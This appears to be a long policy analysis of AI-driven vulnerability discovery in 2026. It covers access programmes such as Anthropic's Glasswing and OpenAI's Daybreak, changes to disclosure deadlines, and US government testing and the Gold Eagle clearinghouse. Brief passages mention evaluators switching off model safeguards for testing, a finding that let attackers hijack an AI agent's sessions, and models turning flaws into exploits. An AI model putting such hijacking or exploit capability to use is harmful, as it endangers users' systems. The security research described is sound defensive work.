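For the first five weeks, partners could not freely share what they had learned. Anthropic said it never had a specific Glasswing non-disclosure agreement, but its contracts with the partners contained confidentiality terms. The partners had asked for these terms before sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them, according to Babu (2026) in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*. Attackers would have reason to target a partner known to hold records of hundreds of unfixed flaws.

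The terms protected members at the expense of everyone else who used the same software. If a bank in the project found a flaw in a common encryption library, a hospital that used the library might need to know too. US Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to object that contracts should not stop anyone from "warning others" about urgent cyber risks, according to Tech Brew, which cited the Wall Street Journal. Financial regulators were also asking what the model had found in banks' systems.

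In mid-May Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally reveal their membership and share findings, tools and code with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, governments, maintainers, the press or the public, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure norms. Anthropic said it had adapted the terms as the programme matured so that key information could reach more defenders. Gottheimer's letter cannot have started the change, because it came about a week after Anthropic had begun to inform partners, but political pressure may have contributed.

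The new terms permit sharing but do not require it, so the bank can protect its own systems without warning the hospital. Requiring companies to report flaws in shared code to its maintainers within a few days would close that gap, though some might then refuse to search shared code at all.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, gives vetted defenders access to models with fewer restrictions on cyber work, and tools for using them. In *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, Moon (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had split the programme into two tiers, with a more advanced cyber model for the higher one. By November, thousands of security professionals were taking part. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, a tier for people who test systems by attacking them.

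Glasswing began by giving selected software makers early access to a model that nobody else could use. Daybreak lets qualified defenders apply for access, much of which comes at or after a model's release. Daybreak's approach can reach many more organisations, but it is less useful to a browser maker that needs to finish fixing its software before the model goes on sale.

OpenAI also searches other organisations' code itself. It said the owners of Firefox and other software had received GPT-6 Cyber's findings and patched them all. Press accounts of the Linux results differ. The Vanguard USA cites one outlet as reporting that the model wrote exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, and another that OpenAI prepared patches for 948 "potential issues". The second claim is much weaker, because a potential issue may turn out to be harmless.

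The search cost $1.2 million. Paying for such searches suits a project with no staff to run a model, whereas Mozilla could direct its own search using its knowledge of Firefox. OpenAI has also begun to automate repairs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes one tool that confirms flaws and retests them after a patch, and another that traces a flaw through the code and drafts the fix. Engineers still review the patches before adding them.

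### Who is left out

Every founding member of Glasswing is based in the United States, and most are among the largest companies in their industries. Critics objected that 40 to 50 organisations could see what Mythos Preview could do before the rest of the world, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. The article argues that looser sharing rules widened the gap between members and outsiders, because members could decide which outsiders to tell. That seems too harsh, since a hospital that receives a warning is better off than one that does not. But outsiders still could not use the model to search their own code.

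Anthropic argues that access has to be limited to be useful, because opening the model to everyone in April would have given it to attackers as soon as defenders. It therefore chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The number of people affected is a sensible criterion, but it favours countries with large populations and companies with worldwide sales, so a tax system that every resident of a country of five million depends on would rank low.

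The June expansion added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Analytics Insight cited reports that Samsung, NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had joined. Each new member first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which lowers the risk of misuse but could exclude small organisations.

In August Anthropic found a way to offer Claude Mythos 5's capabilities to organisations that it would not trust with the model itself. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the danger is greatest when a user can instruct the model directly. A security product can run the model in the background and give customers only the result, such as a suggested patch, so they cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic's business customers could now scan their code with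 Mythos 5 this way.

Anthropic introduced three levels of access on 6 October, and from that date security professionals could apply for more direct use of Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is open to paid account holders, and Glasswing's members move to one of the program's levels.

These measures gave many more defenders access, but the later groups had less time. By the earlier estimate, which is based on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, an open model comparable to Mythos Preview would appear between early August and early November.

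| Group | Access announced | Time before a comparable open model, on that estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | 7 April | 4 to 7 months |
| About 150 more organisations | 2 June | 2 to 5 months |
| Business customers, through a scanning product | 21 August | At most 2½ months |
| Verified security professionals | 6 October | At most 1 month |

The later groups received models newer than Mythos Preview, and these models may find flaws that an attacker's open model would miss. This helps only if the groups can fix the flaws in time. A small software maker that joined in October could have had a few weeks to do work that took more than 100 people at Mozilla.

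Small open-source projects depend mostly on intermediaries. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* presents Glasswing as help for maintainers who "have never faced more stress". Maintainers could apply for access through a separate Anthropic programme, but access alone does not give overworked volunteers more time to fix bugs.

OpenAI has promised more in subsidies for defenders. On 3 September, the day it began to release GPT-6 Astra, it announced in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* $1 billion for subsidised access, training and technical support. This will probably cost OpenAI less than that, because part of the sum is use of its own products.

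Outside the United States, OpenAI has given NATO, ENISA, Ukraine's digital ministry and national cyber agencies in France, Germany and Poland access to its models. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the Polish team used the models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik, a Latvian maker of network equipment. MikroTik released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had observed. A national agency can thus help vendors that no AI developer has selected, but only where a country has a capable agency and a developer is willing to supply it, and all the governments on OpenAI's list are European.

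Foreign defenders' access to American models also depends on the US government. In 2026 it issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a statement from Anthropic. A vendor in Seoul or Warsaw that builds its security work around one American model could lose access even if it had broken no rules.

In November, some researchers with access to Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for defenders, complained that its restrictions put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The complaint becomes stronger as open models improve, because restrictions on the best closed model then hinder defenders more than attackers.

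The developers still decide who qualifies. In October, Anthropic was deciding on applications itself, although when it launched Glasswing it had suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be best suited to run such work. That body could publish its criteria and hear appeals from vendors that a developer had turned down.

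## How long a vendor has before the details are published

A vendor without early access to a model learns of a flaw when somebody reports it. The vendor can then repair the flaw in private until the deadline the finder has set for publishing the details. On 13 November 2026 Google's Project Zero announced that it would shorten its deadline in stages, and Anthropic announced a shorter deadline three days later. Both argued that AI has made flaws harder to keep secret. A shorter deadline protects users only if vendors also repair flaws faster, and there is little evidence yet on whether they will.

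### The rules

Under its old "90+30" rule, Project Zero withheld the details for 30 days after a vendor released a patch by the deadline. The team now publishes them a fixed number of days after reporting the flaw, whether or not a patch exists, according to Help Net Security. It calls this policy "Full X", where X is the number of days.

Anthropic previously gave vendors 90 days before publishing the details of any flaw. Its new limits depend on severity and apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. OpenAI published its policy in June 2025 with open-ended timelines, and in July 2026 it still did "not commit to strict publication timelines".

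| | Project Zero | Anthropic, from January 2027 | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default time before publication | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest | None |
| Extension | None for software; rare exceptions for hardware | 14 days on request if the vendor is making progress | No fixed date to extend |
| Flaw already under attack | 7 days, under a separate Google policy | 7 days, plus 7 on request | May publish without consent |
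| Wait after a patch | None; the date stays the same | Usually 30 days before full technical details | None set |
| Vendor does not answer | The date stays the same | Report to an external coordinator after 15 days; publish at the deadline | May publish or inform an outside body |

Project Zero has dropped the 14-day grace period it used to offer vendors that had nearly finished a fix. It may publish early if the vendor asks or if someone else has already revealed the details. Hardware makers may get longer, as they did for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws.

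Anthropic has kept more discretion over its deadlines. Infosecurity Magazine reported that it will agree separate timetables for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. When one kind of flaw affects many projects at once, Anthropic aims to notify and help them all before it publishes. The deadlines do not cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner.

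Anthropic's policy says the company aims to share details at the deadline or when a patch appears, whichever comes first, but also that it waits 30 days after a patch before publishing "full technical details". These two sentences are hard to reconcile. The most natural reading is that Anthropic publishes a brief notice with the patch and the full technical account a month later. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* called the wording contradictory in June. Anthropic has since changed the numbers in both sentences but not the rest of the wording.

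### A flaw reported on 1 March 2027

Suppose someone reports the use-after-free in Heron, the hypothetical browser, on 1 March 2027, and everyone agrees it is high-severity. If Heron's maker never patches it, the details come out on 31 March under Anthropic's rule, on 30 April under Project Zero's, and on 30 May under the old 90-day limit. With an extension, Anthropic would wait until 14 April. If attackers were already using the flaw, both finders would aim for 8 March.

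A patch changes the publication date under some rules but not others. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* explains how the team counted the days under the old rule.

| Rule | Patch on 21 March | Patch on 20 April | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, new | 20 April | 31 March, or 14 April with an extension | 31 March, or 14 April with an extension |
| Project Zero, new | 30 April | 30 April | 30 April |
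| Project Zero, old | 20 April | 20 May | 30 May |

As the table shows, a vendor that patches quickly now has longer before the details are published than it had under Project Zero's old rule. While X is 90, this applies to every flaw fixed in under 60 days. By 3 November, *Reporting Transparency*, Project Zero's public list of its reports, included 57 fixed flaws for 2026, and vendors had fixed 33 of them in under 60 days. The new policy was announced as a tightening, but it would have delayed publication for more than half of these flaws. It becomes stricter for most vendors only when X falls.

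The first stage also closely resembles a rule that Project Zero tried in 2020, when it waited the full 90 days even if a patch came early. Project Zero hoped vendors would patch sooner to give their users more time to install the patches. But Tim Willis of Project Zero saw no significant shift in how long vendors took, according to The Verge's *Google Project Zero will give a 30-day grace period before disclosing security issues* (2021). Willis already wanted to lower the limits gradually, but thought an immediate move to 60 days would be too disruptive. If the new policy makes vendors faster, the cuts to 60 and 30 days will probably be the reason.

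### Why a secret lasts less long

A long embargo is harder to justify when other people are likely to find the same flaw. In April 2026, Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, reported a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online shop for free. The vendor replied that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. An employee who sorted such reports told him that once someone finds a flaw with an AI tool, nearly identical reports arrive within days. Anand asked how many others had found the flaw without reporting it.

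Eleven reports in six weeks is about one every four days, but that rate is not a reliable guide to software in general. A fault in a shop's checkout is much easier to stumble on than a rare sequence of events in a browser, and Anand wrote about the case because it was striking. Anthropic, which has seen far more flaws, wrote in its 16 November blog post, quoted by ITPro, that it is "seeing a higher rate of vulnerability rediscovery", but it did not give the rate. Its ledger contained 1,654 duplicates in November, though some of those may be bugs that its own models found twice.

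This evidence also doesn't show how often attackers are the ones who rediscover a flaw. VulnCheck's figures on flaws attacked before publication showed no such increase up to June, but attackers' tools have improved since. On 16 November, Google's threat researchers reported finding an exposed server that hosted exploit_agent, a system attackers used to research vulnerabilities and build exploits for them.

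Project Zero's other main argument concerns how quickly attackers can turn a patch into an exploit. It now assumes they need no time at all, though it admits this model is imperfect. With a language model's help, Anand produced a working exploit 30 minutes after downloading the code changes from several security patches for React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The same work used to take experienced people days. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel into exploits within hours, at about $2,000 each.

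This argument supports dropping the wait after a patch, but does not by itself support giving vendors less time to write one. If attackers can work from the patch, holding back the written explanation protects few users. Project Zero adds that the delay can mislead people into thinking the flaw is still secret. Anthropic still keeps a 30-day wait to give users time to install the fix. This wait offers some protection against attackers who lack a strong model or do not notice which of a hundred code changes repairs a security flaw, but little against those who routinely run a model over every new patch.

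Two Linux kernel flaws showed in spring 2026 that secrecy can fail badly. In late April, a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw it had found in a one-hour AI scan. A 732-byte script gave an attacker full control of almost any Linux system dating back to 2017, and within days Iranian attackers were using it to hijack servers. A week later, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had found a related flaw, Dirty Frag, and had agreed with Linux distributors to keep it secret for five days. Within hours, other people independently found and published the same class of flaw. None of the distributors had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours.

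Dirty Frag is a striking example of rediscovery but an unusual one, because Copy Fail had probably just led many researchers to examine similar code. It is also weak evidence for a 30-day deadline over a 90-day one, since an embargo that fails within hours leaves vendors unprepared under either. The only remedy in that case is a way to protect users almost immediately.

### A calculation with invented rates

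A shorter deadline leaves less time for an attacker to find a flaw while it is secret. It also makes the finder more likely to publish the flaw before the vendor has fixed it. A small calculation with invented rates shows how these two effects compare.

Suppose a vendor takes 45 days on average to fix a flaw, and an unfixed flaw is equally likely to be fixed on any given day, however long it has already waited. The chance that the flaw is still unfixed after T days is then e^(−T/45), where e is about 2.718. That chance is 13.5% at a 90-day deadline and 51% at a 30-day deadline.

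Fixes occur at a rate of 1/45 a day and rediscoveries at 1/180. The combined rate is 1/36, so the first of the two events comes after 36 days on average. Fixes are four times as frequent, so rediscovery comes first in one case out of five. With a deadline of T days, the chance that someone rediscovers the flaw before both the fix and the deadline is therefore 0.2 × (1 − exp(−T/36)), or 18% at 90 days and 11% at 30.

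| Average time to fix | Deadline | Still unfixed at the deadline | Rediscovered before fix and deadline | Known to outsiders before a fix, by either route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 90 days | 13.5% | 18% | 27% |
| 45 days | 60 days | 26% | 16% | 35% |
| 45 days | 30 days | 51% | 11% | 55% |
| 15 days | 30 days | 13.5% | 7% | 18% |
| 15 days | 90 days | 0.2% | 8% | 8% |

The last column is smaller than the sum of the two before it because some flaws that people rediscover are also still unfixed at the deadline.

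If vendors work no faster, cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 raises the chance that outsiders learn of a flaw before there is a fix from 27% to 55%. If the average fix takes 15 days, the chance under the 30-day deadline is 18%. For the shorter deadline to leave users no worse off on this measure, vendors would need to cut their average fix time by more than half, to about 20 days.

The last row of the table is a problem for supporters of short deadlines. If vendors took 15 days under either deadline, a 90-day limit would be safer than a 30-day one. In this calculation, a short deadline helps only if it makes vendors work faster.

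The calculation is too simple because it treats every outsider alike. An honest researcher who rediscovers the flaw does no harm, while publication reaches every attacker. But publication also reaches users, who can then switch off the faulty feature or take a server offline, which they cannot do when only an attacker knows about the flaw. The result also depends on the invented rediscovery rate. If someone else found the flaw after 45 days on average instead of 180, the two chances for slow vendors would be 51% and 63%, so the shorter deadline would be worse by 12 percentage points instead of 28. As rediscovery becomes more common, secrecy protects users less and the argument for a short deadline gets stronger.

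### How long vendors took in 2026

The 57 fixes in Project Zero's list took 48 days on average, close to the assumed 45, but the real times follow a different pattern from the invented ones.

| Time since the report | Share of flaws still unfixed, invented rates | Share still unfixed, Project Zero's 57 fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 51% | 67% |
| 60 days | 26% | 37% |
| 90 days | 13.5% | 5% |

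Two-thirds of these flaws would still have been unfixed at a 30-day deadline. But vendors had fixed almost all of them by day 90, which suggests that they plan their work around the deadline and might finish sooner if it were shorter, though the list cannot show how much sooner.

Some of the delay comes from release schedules rather than the difficulty of the repair. Samsung fixed five of the flaws on 6 October, after Project Zero had reported them over two weeks in July and August. Apple fixed eight on 26 October. A company that releases security updates once a month has only one or two chances to meet a 30-day deadline. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys told Infosecurity Magazine that organisations that install updates monthly are now slower than the pace of disclosure.

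The 48-day average also understates how long vendors take, because it leaves out flaws they have yet to fix. Six on the list had passed the 90-day limit, and five of those were in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Two of the Pixel flaws had been waiting since 17 March, or 231 days. Project Zero's figures are easier to trust because it lists its own employer's missed deadlines. The list also shows that even Google, with its resources and its own Project Zero team, can miss the old 90-day deadline.

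### Objections from vendors and maintainers

Before setting the schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most bugs. They worried most that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers while vendors were still learning to repair them faster. The team partly accepted this, so the 30-day limit starts only in 2028. Vendors also warned that some might stop trying if they could not meet the deadline.

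They also object, more convincingly, that a vendor facing a strict date for one finder's reports may fix those first and leave a more dangerous flaw reported by somebody else waiting. Milenkovic called the objection fair but replied that "the alternative was letting attackers set the deadline". That is true only of flaws that attackers have found or soon will. If the finder sets a bad deadline for any other flaw, it can lead to harm that attackers would not otherwise have caused.

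In May 2026, after someone published six flaws in Microsoft's products without giving notice, the company said it was "never justifiable" to put exploit code for unpatched flaws into the hands of attackers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures*. Project Zero does give vendors notice, which is an important difference. But when a vendor misses the deadline, the result is partly the same, because the public gets technical details of an unpatched flaw.

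Marcus Hutchins responded to Project Zero's new policy by warning that maintainers would burn out. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer-run projects had taken 30 days or less to fix every flaw her team reported to them in 2026, except for one that took 31. The team's list supports her claim. It shows five Linux kernel fixes, the slowest of which took 31 days, and four fixes in FreeType, a font-display library, which each took four days or less.

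These projects were much faster than most of the large companies on the list, but the reply addresses only part of Hutchins's objection. Nine or ten flaws are a small sample, many of the kernel's developers are paid to work on it, and Project Zero sends a few carefully written reports about severe bugs. Hutchins is concerned about the total number of reports from all finders, most of which don't come from Project Zero.

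In May, Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average, which is close to the 15 days in the calculation above. But Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs disclosed to them. The average covers only the 14% that were patched fastest, so it is weak evidence of how long the rest will take or that open-source projects normally need only 15 days.

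The candidate patches that Anthropic sends make a 30-day deadline easier to meet, but the deadline starts only when Anthropic sends the report. When the company paces its reports so that maintainers can keep up, some of the waiting moves from the maintainer's queue to Anthropic's, where no deadline applies. An attacker can find the flaw just as easily during that time.

### Whether severity should set the date

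Anthropic gives vendors 30 days for a serious flaw and 45 for a lesser one. Project Zero sets a single deadline for both, reasoning that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do to users but not how likely attackers are to find it.

That premise is open to doubt, since attackers look for flaws worth using and can point a model at the code where they expect to find them. Project Zero's conclusion is better supported, though, because a more severe flaw does more harm both if an attacker finds it in secret and if someone publishes it without a fix. Both harms grow by about the same factor, so severity alone is no reason to publish sooner.

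The better argument for Anthropic's rule is that earlier publication dates for the worst flaws encourage a vendor with limited staff to fix those first, which would partly address the vendors' complaint about priorities. This matters more to Anthropic than to Project Zero because Anthropic's public records include many flaws rated medium or low, while Project Zero reports only bugs with substantial severity and a demonstrated effect.

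Tying deadlines to severity also gives people a reason to argue about ratings. Anthropic will generally defer to the maintainer when they disagree, so a maintainer gains 15 days by rating a flaw medium instead of high. Disagreement is already common. Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers have rated, maintainers put only about half in the top two categories, far fewer than Claude did. If later findings follow the same pattern, the 30-day limit will apply to only about half of them. Project Zero avoids the problem by ignoring the vendor's rating.

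The team also no longer bases the publication date on whether a flaw counts as fixed. Vendors sometimes protect users by temporarily disabling the faulty code, and the team often had to exchange several messages with them before agreeing on a bug's status. It still plans to track fixes and tell the public when a flaw has none.

### VulnCheck's charge that Anthropic missed its own deadlines

Deadlines put pressure on vendors only if vendors believe the finder will publish. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck questioned whether Anthropic would in June 2026, when he counted ten findings in its ledger that it had not disclosed within the 90-day limit. Another 168 were due to pass the limit within 30 days. The ledger had not changed since its launch on 22 May, and Garrity wrote in September that Anthropic had only just updated it. As many as 178 findings could therefore have been overdue by early July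 and remained so for about two months.

Anthropic may have had good reasons for publishing late in some of these cases. Its policy allowed extensions and described the dates as aims, so missing one did not necessarily break the policy. Publishing a serious flaw in a volunteer's project on the due date, with a patch almost ready, could also have done more harm than waiting. But Anthropic names the affected project only when it considers the disclosure window closed, so outsiders could not tell an agreed extension from a neglected entry.

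In November Anthropic confirmed that some high- and critical-severity bugs had passed the 90-day limit, and it gave their maintainers 30 more days before publishing them. *AI 找漏洞太快*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that those still unfixed will appear on Anthropic's dashboard from 1 January 2027. Garrity was therefore right that the limit had not worked as a firm deadline.

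His claim that repairs have stalled is weaker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports his finding that the ledger gained 4,613 entries between September and November, while the number marked as fixed rose by only 15. Over about the same period, Anthropic's total of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629, so the ledger seems to record fixes late or incompletely.

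Project Zero has published flaws before users had a patch, so vendors have reason to take its deadlines seriously. Anthropic has not yet shown that it will do the same, and its new policy allows more exceptions. The first reports under that policy could reach their 30-day limit on 31 January 2027.

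## How governments receive models and vulnerability reports

AI developers let governments test models before release, and people who find software flaws send governments reports to pass on to vendors. In the United States, both channels changed in the summer of 2026, when an executive order gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Treasury leading roles in work that CAISI and CISA had mostly done until then. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, so unlike a browser maker, it may have a use for a flaw that nobody has fixed.

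### What government testers receive and return

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. These gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not include every leading developer and had no provision for telling the public about the tests.

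AISI also needs a developer's consent to test a closed model before release. Testers prefer a version that refuses as little as possible, because a refusal shows only that the safeguards work. AISI therefore switched off the safeguards for its Zero Energy tests. The results show what someone could do with a stolen copy or a very good jailbreak, but not what an ordinary customer could do.

In return, the developer gets an outside measurement and a list of weaknesses to repair. For example, OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the model could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

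The public gets less information than governments do. AISI published its results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the month Anthropic announced the model, and included success rates and test conditions but no exploits. Readers cannot tell how many other tests stayed private, and voluntary access gives testers a reason not to embarrass the company that granted it. Testing open-weight models does not depend on such access, so CAISI and AISI could run Kimi K3 without anyone's permission once Moonshot AI had released it.

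### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role, and the order does not name CAISI.

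The process is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still training meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose together which partners get the model early.

The order classifies models by what they can do, while recent state laws classify them by the computing power used to train them. California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The federal approach could cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking and exclude a very large one that is not. However, a developer has to ask the government whether its model passes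 a classified test, while it can count training operations itself.

Before the signing, a May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Latham & Watkins' lawyers point out that the 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, which comes before any public release.

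If a developer finishes a covered model on 1 March 2027 and participates fully, government testers have the model until 31 March, when the maker of Heron, the hypothetical browser, gets access as a trusted partner. The order sets no minimum time between that date and public release, so Heron's engineers could have three days or three months to search their code. If the developer has already fixed the public release date, the month of government testing shortens the time Heron's engineers have. The developer could avoid this by giving both access in March, since the order does not forbid using less than the full 30 days.

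The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use that section to require a licence, but the clause does not remove powers they have under other laws. A separate clause says that the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not use it to challenge a restriction.

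### An unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to design the benchmark and the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was final but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House also did not disclose when companies would begin using the framework.

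There are good reasons to keep a benchmark secret. A developer that knew the exercises could train a model on them, even by accident, and attackers could use any exercises based on real, unfixed flaws. Neither reason applies to the rules on who may have access to a model, for how long, and what they may do with what they learn. If those rules were published, a smaller developer could see the terms that three of its largest rivals had already reviewed, and software makers would know whether to expect a warning.

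By late August the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, while the order provides access only to covered models. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency was taking a key role in the testing programme and that its deputy director did not say which companies were participating. A practical argument for wider access is that the NSA can find out which models pass the threshold only by also testing some that fail. The agency would also learn which models could help its own operations.

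The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that government systems holding sensitive details about many models would attract attackers. Participating companies may get closer help from security agencies but may also face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

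OpenAI's release of Astra gives some idea of how long a review might last. OpenAI began releasing the model 27 days after promising that government agencies would test it. If the agencies got access on the day of the promise, they had it for close to the maximum time the order allows. Outsiders cannot tell whether the testing took place under the framework or whether Astra counted as a covered model.

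### Limits the White House imposed by other means

The government had already restricted models without using the framework. Its export-control directive made Anthropic suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although export controls normally govern what a company may send or show to foreigners. The Congressional Research Service also wrote on 9 July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

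CNN's Hadas Gold reported on 14 July, in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, that the government had lifted the restriction. Anthropic had released Fable 5 around 9 June, so if the restriction began after the release, it lasted at most about five weeks. Gold also reported that the White House had asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model at the time. A request is weaker than an export control, but a company that sells to the government and may need its approval for other things has reasons to comply.

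According to Gold, this "seemingly haphazard" approach led many in the AI industry to call for more consistent regulation. The two cases may also affect how much developers share when they give the NSA early access to models under the voluntary framework. A developer might share less because the government recently shut down access to a comparable model, or share more because agreeing on safeguards in advance could prevent a sudden order after customers have come to depend on its model. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the Anthropic case will affect companies' compliance. There is little evidence either way so far, since the government has not named the participating companies.

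### How a flaw passes through Gold Eagle

The executive order also required the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" for individual software flaws within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse would stop participants from scanning the same software twice, find and confirm flaws, and help to prioritise and distribute patches. The White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days after the deadline, and said it had already begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities.

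SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as mainly a coordination mechanism. The initiative cannot order anyone to fix vulnerabilities. SC Media reports that the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. SC Media also expected Anthropic to participate.

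Reports that Gold Eagle accepts end up in the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform that CERT/CC runs and CISA uses for coordinated disclosure. Suppose a bank's security team uses a model to find the use-after-free in Heron and reports it through VINCE in August 2026. On CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, the team gives the product and version, describes the flaw and the conditions for exploiting it, lists the tools it used, and attaches one file of up to 10 megabytes. The team then receives a tracking number, and the report stays "pending" while coordinators decide whether to take the case, as CERT/CC's *Case Handling* explains.

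The form was designed for people and can hold several flaws only if they affect the same product. Anthropic, which had reported findings to 680 projects by November, would have needed at least 680 forms. Gold Eagle is meant for such high-volume senders. ExecutiveGov describes it as an addition to VINCE that takes in AI-generated reports in bulk, checks whether they are valid and removes duplicates. A report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure then becomes a case in VINCE.

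If the bank had reported its finding this way after a power company reported the same flaw, Heron's maker should have heard about it only once. A coordinator can then bring in the companies that build on Heron's code. According to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, CISA, the vendor and the finder aim to publish at the same time, so that users learn of the flaw and the remedy together.

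Officials have described the checking only in general terms. An editor at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, told Cybersecurity Dive that automation and AI would analyse and rank the reports before passing them to CERT/CC. A senior White House official told reporters that engineers from industry and government would then triage and fix the flaws.

McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* reported in early August that the new system was not available to the public. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, said in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* that water companies could apply by email to participate. WaterISAC was already taking part and planned to pass relevant information to its members.

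CERT/CC's form then carried a notice of another change. CISA would launch a replacement platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September, and anyone who wanted CISA to act on a report would have to use it after 17 November. The older VINCE would remain as a way to contact CERT/CC.

### Doubts about the clearinghouse

Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and handling, sees value in a body that confirms findings and removes duplicates before they reach maintainers. But a clearinghouse can do this only for the reports it receives, and in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* she argues that researchers elsewhere will keep scanning what they like and reporting to maintainers directly. If five of the eleven people who reported the online shop flaw over six weeks had gone through Gold Eagle, the vendor would still have received seven reports, six direct ones and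 one from the clearinghouse.

Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that validation had become less of a problem because organisations were better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. He thought the government had an important role in telling people about a flaw and what they could do about it. Intelligence agencies know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so they could help a water company choose which of forty patches to install first. The security company Mandiant found in March that patches came an average of seven days after exploits, so speed matters.

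A single national list of priorities will also be wrong for many of the organisations that follow it. A flaw in a patient records program, for example, may be an emergency for a hospital and irrelevant to a bank. A 2026 CISA directive gives federal agencies four criteria for deciding which updates are urgent, and according to Moussouris, two and possibly three of them depend on the organisation's own circumstances.

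It is also unclear whether the system has enough staff. On 28 October, CISA's Jay Gazlay said that Gold Eagle was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. OpenSSF's Christopher Robinson estimates that checking a report by hand takes two to eight hours. Even at two hours each, 200,000 reports would take 400,000 hours, or a year's work for about 200 people. Gazlay said that AI would sort the submissions first. If it filtered out 95% of them, 10 to 40 people could check the remaining 10,000 in a year. That team would be affordable, but the process would rely heavily on the filter. If 2,000 of the reports described dangerous flaws and the filter wrongly rejected 5% of those, 100 reports of dangerous flaws would go unread.

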